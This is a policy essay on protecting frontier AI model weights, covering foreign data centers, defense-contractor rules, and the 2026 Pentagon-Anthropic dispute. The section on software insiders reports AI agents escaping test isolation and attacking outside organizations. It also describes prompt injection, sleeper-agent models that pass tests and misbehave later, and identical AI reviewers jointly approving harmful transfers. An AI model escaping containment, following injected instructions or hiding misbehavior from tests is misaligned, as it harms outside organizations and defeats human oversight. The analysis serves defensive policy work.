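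The evidence that other countries depend on foreign AI resources is strong. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much. About 70 percent of the national AI projects in one index involve a foreign partner, usually an American one.

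The evidence that allies need the best models to defend themselves is weaker. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that within 18 months the best public models went from making almost no progress on a realistic simulated attack to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt. But Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software, and that a country with little money would gain more from fixing those.

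They recommend that countries keep copies of freely downloadable models, along with the chips to run them. A British-American test of one such model, the Chinese Kimi K3, suggests that a defender with only this backup would be worse off but not helpless. The strongest closed models completed a simulated network intrusion in six or seven of ten attempts, while Kimi K3 completed it in one. In another test, the closed models achieved the most serious kind of exploit on about 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

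Restrictions could also reduce American influence. For years the United States degraded the civilian GPS signal, and even after it stopped in 2000, it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Allies without reliable access to American AI could likewise build their own models or, for much less money, use Chinese ones.

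Woodward and Rogoyski admit that they generalize from one episode, which lasted less than three weeks, and their work was not peer reviewed. Their argument is also about access to a service, which doesn't depend on where the weights are stored. A hospital in Manchester can use a model whose weights never leave Virginia. Strict security for weights would therefore not have to cut off allies, though they would have no copy of the model to run if the US government later ended their access.

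### Keep the weights at home, or share the standard?

Keeping the most sensitive weights in the United States is the simpler answer. A thief needs only one copy, so strong security at American sites can't make up for weak security at a foreign one. As a hypothetical example, if a lab has three American sites, each with a 1 percent chance of losing the weights in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of a loss from at least one site is about 3 percent. Adding a foreign site with a 5 percent risk raises that to about 7.8 percent.

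The need for electricity is a better reason to accept that extra risk than distance from users. Projects totaling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting to connect to the American grid, according to The National, and the UAE can build faster. If labs can't get enough power at home, a ban on foreign sites could cost them more than the security measures. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel through fiber from Virginia to Abu Dhabi and back, so distance hardly matters if an answer takes several seconds to write.

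Common standards would let labs use sites and staff in countries the US trusts. Belfield proposes an international agency that would align national rules and check that governments enforce them. Countries that joined would get access to advanced chips. A small group of close allies could adopt common standards sooner. Since 2024, approved companies in Britain and Australia have been able to receive many American military technologies without individual licenses. A similar arrangement for AI could accept British vetting, allow joint inspections, and commit Washington to consulting allies before it restricts access and publishing its reasons.

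A common security standard would work much better for London than for Abu Dhabi. Britain already has a vetting system that American agencies trust, and its government doesn't own the building. In Abu Dhabi, a standard could specify how thick the walls must be, but it couldn't stop the host government or Iran from being interested in what's inside.

The best arrangement is probably to keep unreleased and newly released weights in the United States and let researchers in London work on them from an office that Britain clears to a shared standard. Sites in the Gulf could run models whose theft would do little harm, such as older ones that rivals have already matched. OpenAI would need to decide which models qualify before it loads any onto the chips in Abu Dhabi, since it can't recall a stolen copy.

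## Where does the comparison with defense contractors fail?

Much of the trouble abroad arises because labs sell to the whole world, while a typical defense contractor sells mainly to its own government. Labs also differ from contractors in what they sell, how fast they work and who understands their technology. Some of these differences would make contractor rules much less effective at a lab, but others matter less than they seem to.

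### The main customer

Lockheed Martin gets almost three-quarters of its sales from the US government. The government can write security requirements into its contracts and let the company bill it for much of the cost of meeting them. Lockheed complies because it has few other buyers for its fighter jets.

AI labs depend on the government much less than defense contractors do. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported that the Defense Department had chosen Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop uses of AI for national security, with each award capped at $200 million. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $90 million a day, so it took the company a little over two days to bring in the maximum value of its two-year award. At that pace, a security requirement that cost Anthropic 1 percent of a year's sales would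 cost $326 million, more than the entire award could pay.

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other companies' models within weeks. Two months later, investors still put $81 billion into Anthropic's stock market listing.

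The government could become a more important customer. More than 1.7 million of the Defense Department's 3 million personnel have used its AI portal, GenAI.mil, according to РБК-Україна's *ChatGPT і Grok заходять у Пентагон*. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes an intimate relationship between the military and the four labs, based on records The Intercept sued to obtain. But the Pentagon would have to spend about $6.5 billion a year with Anthropic to account for a fifth of the company's revenue at the 2026 pace. That is 65 times the yearly average of the contract ceiling.

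Even providing a fifth of a company's revenue might not give the government much control over it. SpaceX got about that share of its 2025 revenue from federal agencies, according to its *S-1/A*, a filing for its stock market listing. The company still told investors that it might put its own launches ahead of additional government contracts to reach its goals for computing in orbit. It also warned that close ties to the US military could put off consumers and foreign governments. This is another reason protecting a lab's commercial weights would probably take a law rather than a contract.

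### A product that anyone can use

The maker of a secret weapon sells only to buyers the government has approved, while an engineer in Paris can open an OpenAI account in a few minutes and start questioning its model. To serve customers like her, the lab has to keep the weights on machines that answer requests from the internet. Customers can also copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. If the lab served only government-approved customers, it would lose most of its business.

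Defense contractors' products can also end up in an adversary's hands. Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011 and later displayed aircraft that looked much like it. A captured drone reveals its shape and materials but not the design files, which the contractor still holds. A lab that releases only its model's answers is in a similar position.

The comparison works best for models a lab hasn't released. The Cipher Brief focused on these, including future products still in testing and specialized models that help with AI research. Only the lab's staff and approved testers use them, as with a prototype aircraft, so the lab could isolate them without turning customers away. Isolation would slow the lab's researchers but protect the weights when a thief would gain the most from them.

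### Pace

Lockheed won the contract to develop the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the Marine Corps declared its first F-35 squadron ready for combat in 2015. A design secret from such a program can stay valuable for decades, so it hardly matters if the government takes a year to clear an engineer or approve a building.

AI companies can't wait months for security clearances. SpaceX told investors that it had the first cluster of its Colossus data center running in 122 days, compared with about two years for a typical new 100-megawatt site, although SpaceX started with an existing factory. Top Secret clearances have often taken more than half a year recently, so a technician who applied for one on the first day of construction could still have been waiting two months after the data center opened.

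A simple calculation shows why delay hurts a lab more. If a secret loses half its value every h months, and protection takes d months to arrive, the share of its value left to protect is

2^(−d/h).

Suppose protection takes eight months. A weapon secret that loses half its value every ten years still has about 95 percent of it left. A model that loses half its value every eight months has only 50 percent left. (These rates are invented.)

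The government could avoid most of this loss by clearing people and buildings before a model exists, since the same people and buildings serve several generations of models. The fast pace is a better objection to rules that name particular software or require an official to approve every change. A rule could instead require a lab to withstand a realistic break-in test twice a year and let its engineers decide how.

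### Researchers who change employers

Coxon, the researcher who warned about spies in the labs, himself moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. California law voids most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. SpaceX told investors that it had lost new employees to competitors before it could benefit from training them. Its AI staff remained unsettled after it bought xAI in February 2026. In March, after a series of departures, Musk said xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*.

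When defense engineers change employers, the government still controls the classified information they know. It decides whether the new employer may work with that information, and their nondisclosure agreements still bind them. A researcher who leaves an AI lab knows methods that her old employer owns and her new one would like to have. Trade-secret law forbids her to hand them over, but it's hard to prove which ideas she brought with her.

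Few methods stay inside one lab for long. Suppose 15 percent of researchers leave for a rival each year. If five people know a method, there is a 56 percent chance that at least one of them takes it to a rival within a year. If fifty people know it, the chance is above 99.9 percent.

A researcher's move between two labs in San Francisco matters much less for national security than a move to Shenzhen, although each additional lab that has a method gives spies another target. The government should be wary of classifying training methods to stop them from spreading. Classification might prevent a researcher from using her own best idea in her next job, and it would protect the leading labs from competitors as well as from spies. Congress already restricts some former intelligence officers from working for foreign governments. A similar rule for the few people who know a lab's most important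 methods would fit the problem better than classification.

### Who understands the technology

The Air Force paid for its stealth aircraft, specified what they had to do and tested them. It could therefore give its contractors a classification guide, a list of facts about the aircraft to keep secret. The government funded some of the academic research behind today's AI, but private investors paid for the frontier models, and the labs decided how to build them.

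The Cipher Brief warned that Chinese hackers who target unreleased American models could end up knowing more about them than American security officials do. This would make a classification guide hard to write, because an official who can't tell which of a lab's fifty training techniques matter has to protect all of them or guess.

The government does specify some of what it buys. The military asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom declines a request (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). The request describes how the model should behave and leaves the training to OpenAI. Vincent also reports early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use, so officials may learn more about how labs adapt them.

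The expertise gap between AI labs and the government is easy to exaggerate, because the government doesn't fully understand everything it buys from defense contractors either. Engine makers, for example, know more than the Air Force about casting turbine blades. An inspector can also check who entered a room or copied a file without understanding the file.

A guard's lack of technical knowledge does more harm when the guard has to judge a specialist's work as it happens. In 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had let engineers in China help maintain Defense Department cloud systems under the supervision of Americans with security clearances, known as "digital escorts". The escorts entered the engineers' commands, but many lacked the skill to recognize a harmful one. Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work after the report. A cleared guard watching a lab's researchers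 write training code would probably be no better at recognizing harmful code.

### When the insider is software

The rules for contractors are designed for human insiders. In July 2026 OpenAI's own AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out long tasks) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely culprits a week after the attack ended.

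Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during badly configured tests. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that by August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures. In these cases the agents attacked other organizations and did not steal weights for a foreign state. But an agent that can escape a test environment might also be able to move files out of it.

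A clearance investigation would be useless for an AI agent, because it has no debts or foreign relatives to look into and the threat of prison doesn't deter it. A foreign intelligence service could also take control of an agent without recruiting anyone. One way is prompt injection, which SpaceX's filing lists among the risks of its AI tools. An attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page or a bug report, and the model may follow them as if they came from its user.

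Agents also weaken the rule that two people must approve a sensitive action. Suppose each reviewer has a probability q of wrongly approving a harmful transfer of weights. The probability that both approve it is

q² + ρq(1 − q),

where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. If q is 1 percent and the reviewers are two people who make mistakes independently, ρ is 0 and the harmful transfer gets through once in 10,000 attempts. If the reviewers are two copies of the same model with the same blind spot, ρ can be close to 1, and it gets through about once in 100. At least one reviewer should therefore be a person.

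Other contractor controls work on software with few changes. A lab can apply the need-to-know principle by giving each agent access only to the files its task requires. It can limit what leaves the network and keep logs that agents can't edit. It can also do something like vetting by testing a model before giving it access and again after every update. But The Cipher Brief described "sleeper agent" models that researchers had built to pass safety tests and misbehave later. A lab should therefore restrict even an agent that has passed its tests.

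### Companies that do both kinds of work

A company can serve hundreds of millions of ordinary users and still keep classified work separate. In 2024 Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud with no internet connection for US intelligence agencies. Google offers a disconnected version of its cloud that the government has approved for Secret and Top Secret data.

Strict security for classified work doesn't necessarily improve security in the rest of the company. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at the State and Commerce Departments. A government review board later called Microsoft's security culture inadequate, although the company was already running classified clouds.

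SpaceX is the most revealing case because it was already a defense contractor when it bought xAI. It later renamed the business SpaceXAI and then, in October, SpaceXSI (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). According to NDTV, Coxon contrasted SpaceX with other labs, calling it a defense contractor with strict background checks and restrictions on hiring foreign nationals.

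SpaceX's public documents don't show that the people who train its models work under defense-contractor rules. In a filing, SpaceX told investors that certain government contracts require facility clearances and that certain employees need personal ones. It described needing permission to share controlled technology with foreign employees in connection with its launch and satellite operations. It also said that much of the talent for its advanced technical jobs is international and that tighter immigration rules could hurt hiring. It said that attackers might steal model weights and that export controls apply to its AI products, but it described no contractor rule that protects the weights.

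SpaceX's job advertisements support the same conclusion. Three advertisements for people to train or improve models mentioned neither citizenship nor ITAR, the export rules for military technology: SpaceXAI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), for multimodal models; SpaceXSI's *Member of Technical Staff*, for general model training; and SpaceXSI's *Model Engineer, Post-Training & RL*. The month after the purchase, the company also advertised a job on model reasoning in London, in xAI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026).

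Oddly, some jobs further from the models did have an ITAR condition, including xAI's *Technical Recruiter* and SpaceXAI's *Sr. Security Engineer*. These employees may work with systems or staff from the rocket business, though the advertisements don't explain the difference. Even these jobs don't require citizenship, since the condition admits green-card holders and other foreigners who can get State Department authorization.

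The security engineer would also oversee compliance mainly with commercial and general government standards. Experience with CMMC, the Defense Department's certification for contractors, was only "a plus". By contrast, SpaceX's *Member of Technical Staff, Government* required a Top Secret clearance for work on Starshield AI, which SpaceX provides to federal agencies.

SpaceX could screen model trainers in ways it doesn't advertise, and a condition missing from a job advertisement is weak evidence about what happens after hiring. Still, the most likely reading is that SpaceX applies contractor rules to its rockets, satellites and classified AI projects but not to most of its AI staff or its commercial weights.

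SpaceX also sells computing power to Anthropic. If Anthropic runs its models on SpaceX's machines, some of its weights are stored in a building owned by a defense contractor that is also a competitor. SpaceX's duties to the Pentagon would not by themselves cover Anthropic's commercial weights.

### Which duties would fit a lab

| Contractor duty | Fit | What a lab would need |
|---|---|---|
| Report breaches quickly | Good | The same duty, extended to AI agents that escape their limits |
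| Guard sites and restrict entry | Good | Strictest protection for unreleased weights |
| Admit outside inspectors | Good | Testers who also understand AI systems |
| Disclose foreign owners | Good | Little change |
| Vet people with sensitive access | Needs redesign | Checks that match each person's access, with separate tests and limits for AI agents |
| Follow a government list of secrets | Needs redesign | A short list written with the labs, with early expiry dates |
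| Keep secrets after leaving | Needs redesign | Limits on work for foreign states, with free movement between American labs |
| Serve only approved users | Poor, once a model is public | Customer checks and monitoring |
| Qualify through a classified contract | Poor | A law that covers frontier labs directly |
| Lose government business for violations | Poor | Fines or limits on training |

The government could start with the four duties that fit well, because they require neither a security clearance for every researcher nor a decision about which training methods are state secrets. SpaceX would be a sensible place to try the redesigned duties because it already has cleared staff and experience with government inspections. A trial there could show how much it costs to extend protection from classified projects to commercial model weights.

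## Would security help give the government control of the labs?

Government inspectors, vetting and guards would make a lab harder to steal from. They would also give officials ways to pressure it, for example by threatening to withdraw a clearance unless the lab dropped a rule about how the military may use its model. No public case shows an American agency doing this to an AI lab. The nearest example is the Defense Department's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, which arose from procurement and concerned the terms on which the department could use the company's model, Claude, rather than how to protect the company from spies.

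### Two limits in a contract

Intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic couldn't technically enforce these terms or see how the department used the model. While these limits were in place, the department's counterintelligence agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

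In the fall of 2025 the Defense Department wanted to add Claude to its AI portal, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms in every contract for AI services.

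Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense, to make it supply Claude without the limits. The first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

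Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Defense Department and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the ban covered Amazon and Google, which work for the Pentagon and supply Anthropic with computing power.

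The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies cut Anthropic off within days. On March 2, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Anthropic received formal notice of the supply-chain designation on March 4. The same day, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

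Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, far more than its contract with the department was worth. Most of the pressure therefore came from the measures' effect on other companies. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about what would happen if they kept working with it.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had invoked two supply-chain laws, so Anthropic had to go to two courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

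| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | Suspended the designation on March 26 | Refused to suspend it on April 8 |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Defense Department, 2–1, September 25 |
| Position in late November | Designation blocked, along with the bans of February 27 | Designation in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

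In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticizing it, and had denied the company a chance to respond first. The law in her case concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a national security system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do that, and found that Hegseth had no legal authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

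Michael's four-page memo contained the government's entire justification. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it can't reach a model once the department has installed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin found this unsupported too, though she left the department free to choose another supplier.

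The D.C. Circuit deferred more to the government. In April it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military decisions during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks it considered authorized.

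Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The two rulings rest on compatible facts. Anthropic can't change a model it has delivered, but it decides what the next one will refuse to do. The D.C. Circuit majority counted that ability as a risk even if the company uses it openly. Anthropic replies that this turns a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic has a point, since a company that sells the army a truck with a speed limiter has also built a restriction into its product.

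Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defense work. Other agencies can still use Claude, and contractors can still use it in their other work.

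### What a purchasing dispute can show

This dispute isn't evidence that security partnerships lead to coercion, because nobody threatened to stop warning Anthropic about spies, and no public document suggests that officials used anything they had learned while vetting the company. In April, while the lawsuits were under way, White House officials discussed how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model with strong cyber abilities.

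The case does show that officials were willing to use a national security power to win a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic's clearance did not protect it. The courts quickly stopped the broadest measures, but they have left one designation in force for more than eight months.

Anthropic also kept both of its limits, which it could do because it earned so little from the government. But if a defense-style regime had required its researchers to hold government clearances to work on their own weights, an official could have stopped the company's next training run by suspending those clearances. Mandatory clearances would give officials power over the company's commercial business, not just its government contracts.

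### The clause against kill switches

Three months after the designation, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which made part of the Pentagon's position policy for all the national security agencies. The agencies must ensure, through contract terms or other means, that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that American forces depend on.

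The clause covers what a company can do, so a promise never to switch off a model wouldn't be enough. If soldiers use a model through the company's own servers, the company can cut them off. A fixed copy on a government system prevents this, and the facts in Lin's ruling suggest that the department's copies of Claude already met the standard. But someone has to guard the weights in every additional copy, so the clause could make theft by a foreign state easier, even though it makes sabotage by the supplier harder.

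The clause by itself doesn't forbid a written rule against mass surveillance, because such a rule doesn't give the company any power to prevent use. Hegseth's "any lawful use" requirement does forbid such rules. It is less clear whether the clause forbids a model trained to refuse certain tasks. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the department could plausibly argue that the refusal prevents use, although it would have known about the refusal when it accepted the model.

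Emergencies are harder still. If a lab discovers that a foreign intelligence service has corrupted a model the military is using, it should be able to reach an official who can approve a shutdown within minutes. Contracts should name that official in advance.

NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year but must report them to two White House advisers. The memo also offers willing companies help against spies from Hegseth's department and others. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this combination as a source of leverage, with contracts and security help as the incentives and termination as the penalty.

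### How protection could become leverage

Security clearances are probably the strongest of these tools. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of people at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, because it employed Chris Krebs. Krebs, a former official, had rejected Trump's claims about the 2020 election. He resigned from the company about a week later. An official could similarly press a lab to fire a critic, remove a usage limit or delay a publication.

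Courts give companies little protection when the government denies clearances. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that judges should generally not second-guess a decision to deny one. A company can still argue that the government acted to punish speech, and in 2025 several judges blocked orders that had suspended clearances at law firms. But the company would have to prove that motive, and most officials are less open about their motives than Trump and Hegseth were.

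Information gives an agency a less visible kind of power over a lab. An inspector would learn which weaknesses the lab hasn't fixed, what it plans to release and how far ahead of its rivals it is. A procurement office with that knowledge could negotiate a better price or threaten an embarrassing investigation. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose confidential business information without authorization, but it does much less to stop one government office from using what another has learned.

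Government staff inside a lab could ask for access to unreleased models, report on internal arguments about military work, or take an interest in the lab's customers. In 2006 a former AT&T technician said that the NSA was copying internet traffic in a room in a San Francisco building. People tell chatbots about their health, politics and marriages, so an intelligence officer stationed at a lab would be close to many private conversations. The Fourth Amendment and federal privacy law generally require legal process before the government can demand records of these conversations. They offer less protection if the lab shares the records voluntarily, and a lab that wants to keep its clearance may agree too readily.

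A lab could also come to depend on warnings or buildings that only the government provides. If it trained its models in a government-owned SL5 facility, as Nevo proposes, the government could ask for priority use of the chips or changes to the model. The NSA could pass on warnings more slowly to a lab that had annoyed the White House, and the lab might never find out. The Constitution limits the government's power to make people give up their rights in return for a benefit. But NSPM-11 gives companies no enforceable right to receive help, so a lab would need a lease or contract that said when the government could withdraw that help.

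Losing government contracts is the weakest threat, at least for a lab that sells mostly to the public. The government can usually cancel a contract for its own convenience. The Supreme Court has held that it can't do so simply to punish a contractor's speech, though judges weigh the contractor's right to speak against the government's interests as a customer. Lin asked the government's lawyer whether it could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no. The threat is much more serious if it extends to a lab's suppliers and customers, as it did in Hegseth's announcement.

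### Who should control the technology?

Some people would welcome more state control because they think it is dangerous for a few executives, whom voters can't remove, to control technology that could decide wars. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other role in operations, but even having to call a company for permission would be a bad way to run a war.

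This worry has a precedent. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to turn on his Starlink satellite internet service near Crimea for an attack on Russia's fleet, so one businessman's judgment about the risk of escalation shaped a military operation. Someone who admires Musk's decision can still object to his having had the power to make it. Aschenbrenner reaches a similar conclusion from his forecasts about AI and argues for a state-led project.

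The opposing view is that a government, which already has police, an army and intelligence services, is the last institution that should also control the most capable AI. Rulers have always needed many people to carry out surveillance and use force, and some of those people refuse unlawful or cruel orders. If AI did much of this work, fewer people would be in a position to refuse, but a company could still provide some of that check by declining to supply a surveillance system. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and called for firm limits on how governments use AI, in democracies as well as dictatorships.

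Secrecy makes government control more dangerous. If a lab's most important work becomes classified, outside researchers can't check its safety claims, journalists have to sue for records, and employees risk prison if they disclose wrongdoing. Merging a lab with the government could also give the lab too much influence over the government. Officials who depended on the lab's model and shared its secrets would be reluctant to penalize it, and they might use security rules to keep its competitors out.

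People from more than one political camp share this concern. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) supported Anthropic on behalf of groups that included the libertarian Cato Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Retired senior military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google also supported the company in the D.C. Circuit case. In Lin's court, 38 people who work in AI warned that the measures would discourage experts from discussing how the technology might go wrong.

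Both positions are strongest against an institution that nobody can check. The government should make military decisions, and Amodei agrees. He has said his two limits "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. That doesn't entitle the government to compel a company to build whatever the military wants, or to ruin it for refusing. When Lin first suspended the measures in March, she wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

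That answer works only if the department has other good suppliers, so that one company's refusal is just an inconvenience. If a single lab were far ahead of the others, its refusal would come close to the veto that Hegseth described. NSPM-11 directs agencies to buy from multiple vendors, and the Pentagon's plan to move its classified work to other companies suggests that Anthropic did not have a veto in 2026. The case for state control would be much stronger if one lab's lead grew to several years.

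### Do the proposed safeguards work?

The most obvious safeguard is to put an agency that doesn't buy AI for the government in charge of lab security. This would help most against the misuse of contracts and inside information, because the people negotiating with a lab would not also judge its security. The Pentagon's regulations already required a version of this. The under secretary for intelligence was supposed to assess Anthropic's risk, but Michael assessed it while he was negotiating the contract.

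Placing security in another department would protect a lab from an angry under secretary, but it would do little against an order from the president. After Trump's post, civilian agencies that had no part in the dispute cut Anthropic off, some within hours. Offices in the Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, also removed Anthropic's products.

Congress could also limit what an agency may do with the information it collects. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a useful model. It generally barred the government from using companies' shared threat reports to regulate their lawful activities. A law for AI labs could bar agencies from using security findings in contract talks, unrelated investigations or decisions about a lab's competitors. Congress would need to make this law permanent, because the 2015 act lapsed for about six weeks in late 2025.

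Misuse of what inspectors learn would be difficult to prove, because an official who knows about a lab's weakness can drive a harder bargain without ever mentioning it. One solution comes from American criminal law, where prosecutors who compel a witness to testify in exchange for immunity must later prove that any evidence they use against the witness came from another source. An agency that acted against a lab soon after inspecting it could likewise have to prove that its evidence did not come from the inspection. This would protect labs well against retaliation in a formal case, but it would do little to stop officials from sharing information informally.

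A right to appeal could limit the government's power to withdraw clearances. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Egan* left room for Congress to provide more review, and Congress could let a lab appeal to an independent panel with cleared lawyers and judges. The timing of an appeal matters as much as the right to one. Hegseth gave Anthropic 30 days to appeal but made the designation effective immediately. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that Anthropic could easily have corrected the department's main misunderstanding if anyone had asked. Michael's first declaration in the lawsuit repeated the claim that Anthropic could shut off Claude during an operation, but his second, a week later, dropped it.

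A lab should therefore get a hearing before it loses a clearance, except in a real emergency. Even an emergency suspension should lapse after perhaps two weeks unless the panel renews it. Lin took 17 days after Anthropic sued to suspend the measures before her. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide its case, and the designation stayed in force throughout. A lab in a close race could lose most of what it sued to protect in 200 days, even if it then won its appeal.

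A lab that depends on government intelligence and sites could lose them for political reasons, and it can't sue over a warning it never received. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring agencies to tell its intelligence committees whenever they cut a lab's help or access, and why. Members of both parties would then see whether help stopped each time a lab criticized the president.

Such reports have a discouraging record. Before designating a supply chain risk, the defense secretary must explain the decision to several congressional committees. Hegseth's letters didn't describe what milder measures the department had considered, and Congress didn't ask for more. After NSPM-11, Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, but a senator in the minority can't compel them. Reports would work better if an agency automatically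 lost its authority to act when it left out an explanation.

Independent auditors could replace many of the officials who might otherwise work inside a lab. The auditors could test the lab's defenses and tell the government only whether the lab had met the standard, without passing on the lab's plans or its customers' conversations. Both the lab and the government would have to accept the auditor, and a common fund could pay the fees so that neither could punish an honest report.

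Auditors can't replace counterintelligence officers, who need to investigate people and handle secret sources. Some auditors would also need clearances, which the government could withdraw, so they would depend on the same appeal panel as the labs. Where officials have to work on site, auditors could check the logs of what the officials read and copied.

None of these measures would have fully protected Anthropic from a president determined to punish it. The most useful additional rule would limit what the government can do after a security finding. The government could stop using a lab's product or require the lab to fix a specific weakness, but it could never forbid other companies from doing unrelated business with the lab. Lin held that one of the supply-chain laws already works this way, and Congress could write the same limit into any new security law for AI labs.

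## Could voluntary partnerships be enough?

A lab that can turn down government help has less to fear from officials than one that needs their permission to train a model. The United States relies mainly on voluntary arrangements. Between June and October 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on early access to models, issued the memorandum NSPM-11, reached an accord with six technology executives and set up a task force. Only NSPM-11 deals directly with keeping spies out of the labs.

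### Help for willing companies

In NSPM-11, Trump gave the defense secretary, the energy secretary, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". That made the deadline October 3, 2026. The White House text lists the kinds of help the partnerships may include:

- intelligence about threats
- joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems to find their weaknesses
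- assistance with vetting staff
- joint security research that companies can't undertake alone
- better physical and cyber protection for data centers
- technical support like that given to defense contractors

The last item comes closest to treating labs like defense contractors. The NSA already offers contractors free services, such as blocking connections to malicious websites and scanning their internet-facing systems for weaknesses. A lab could get similar support without needing a clearance or facing inspections or penalties.

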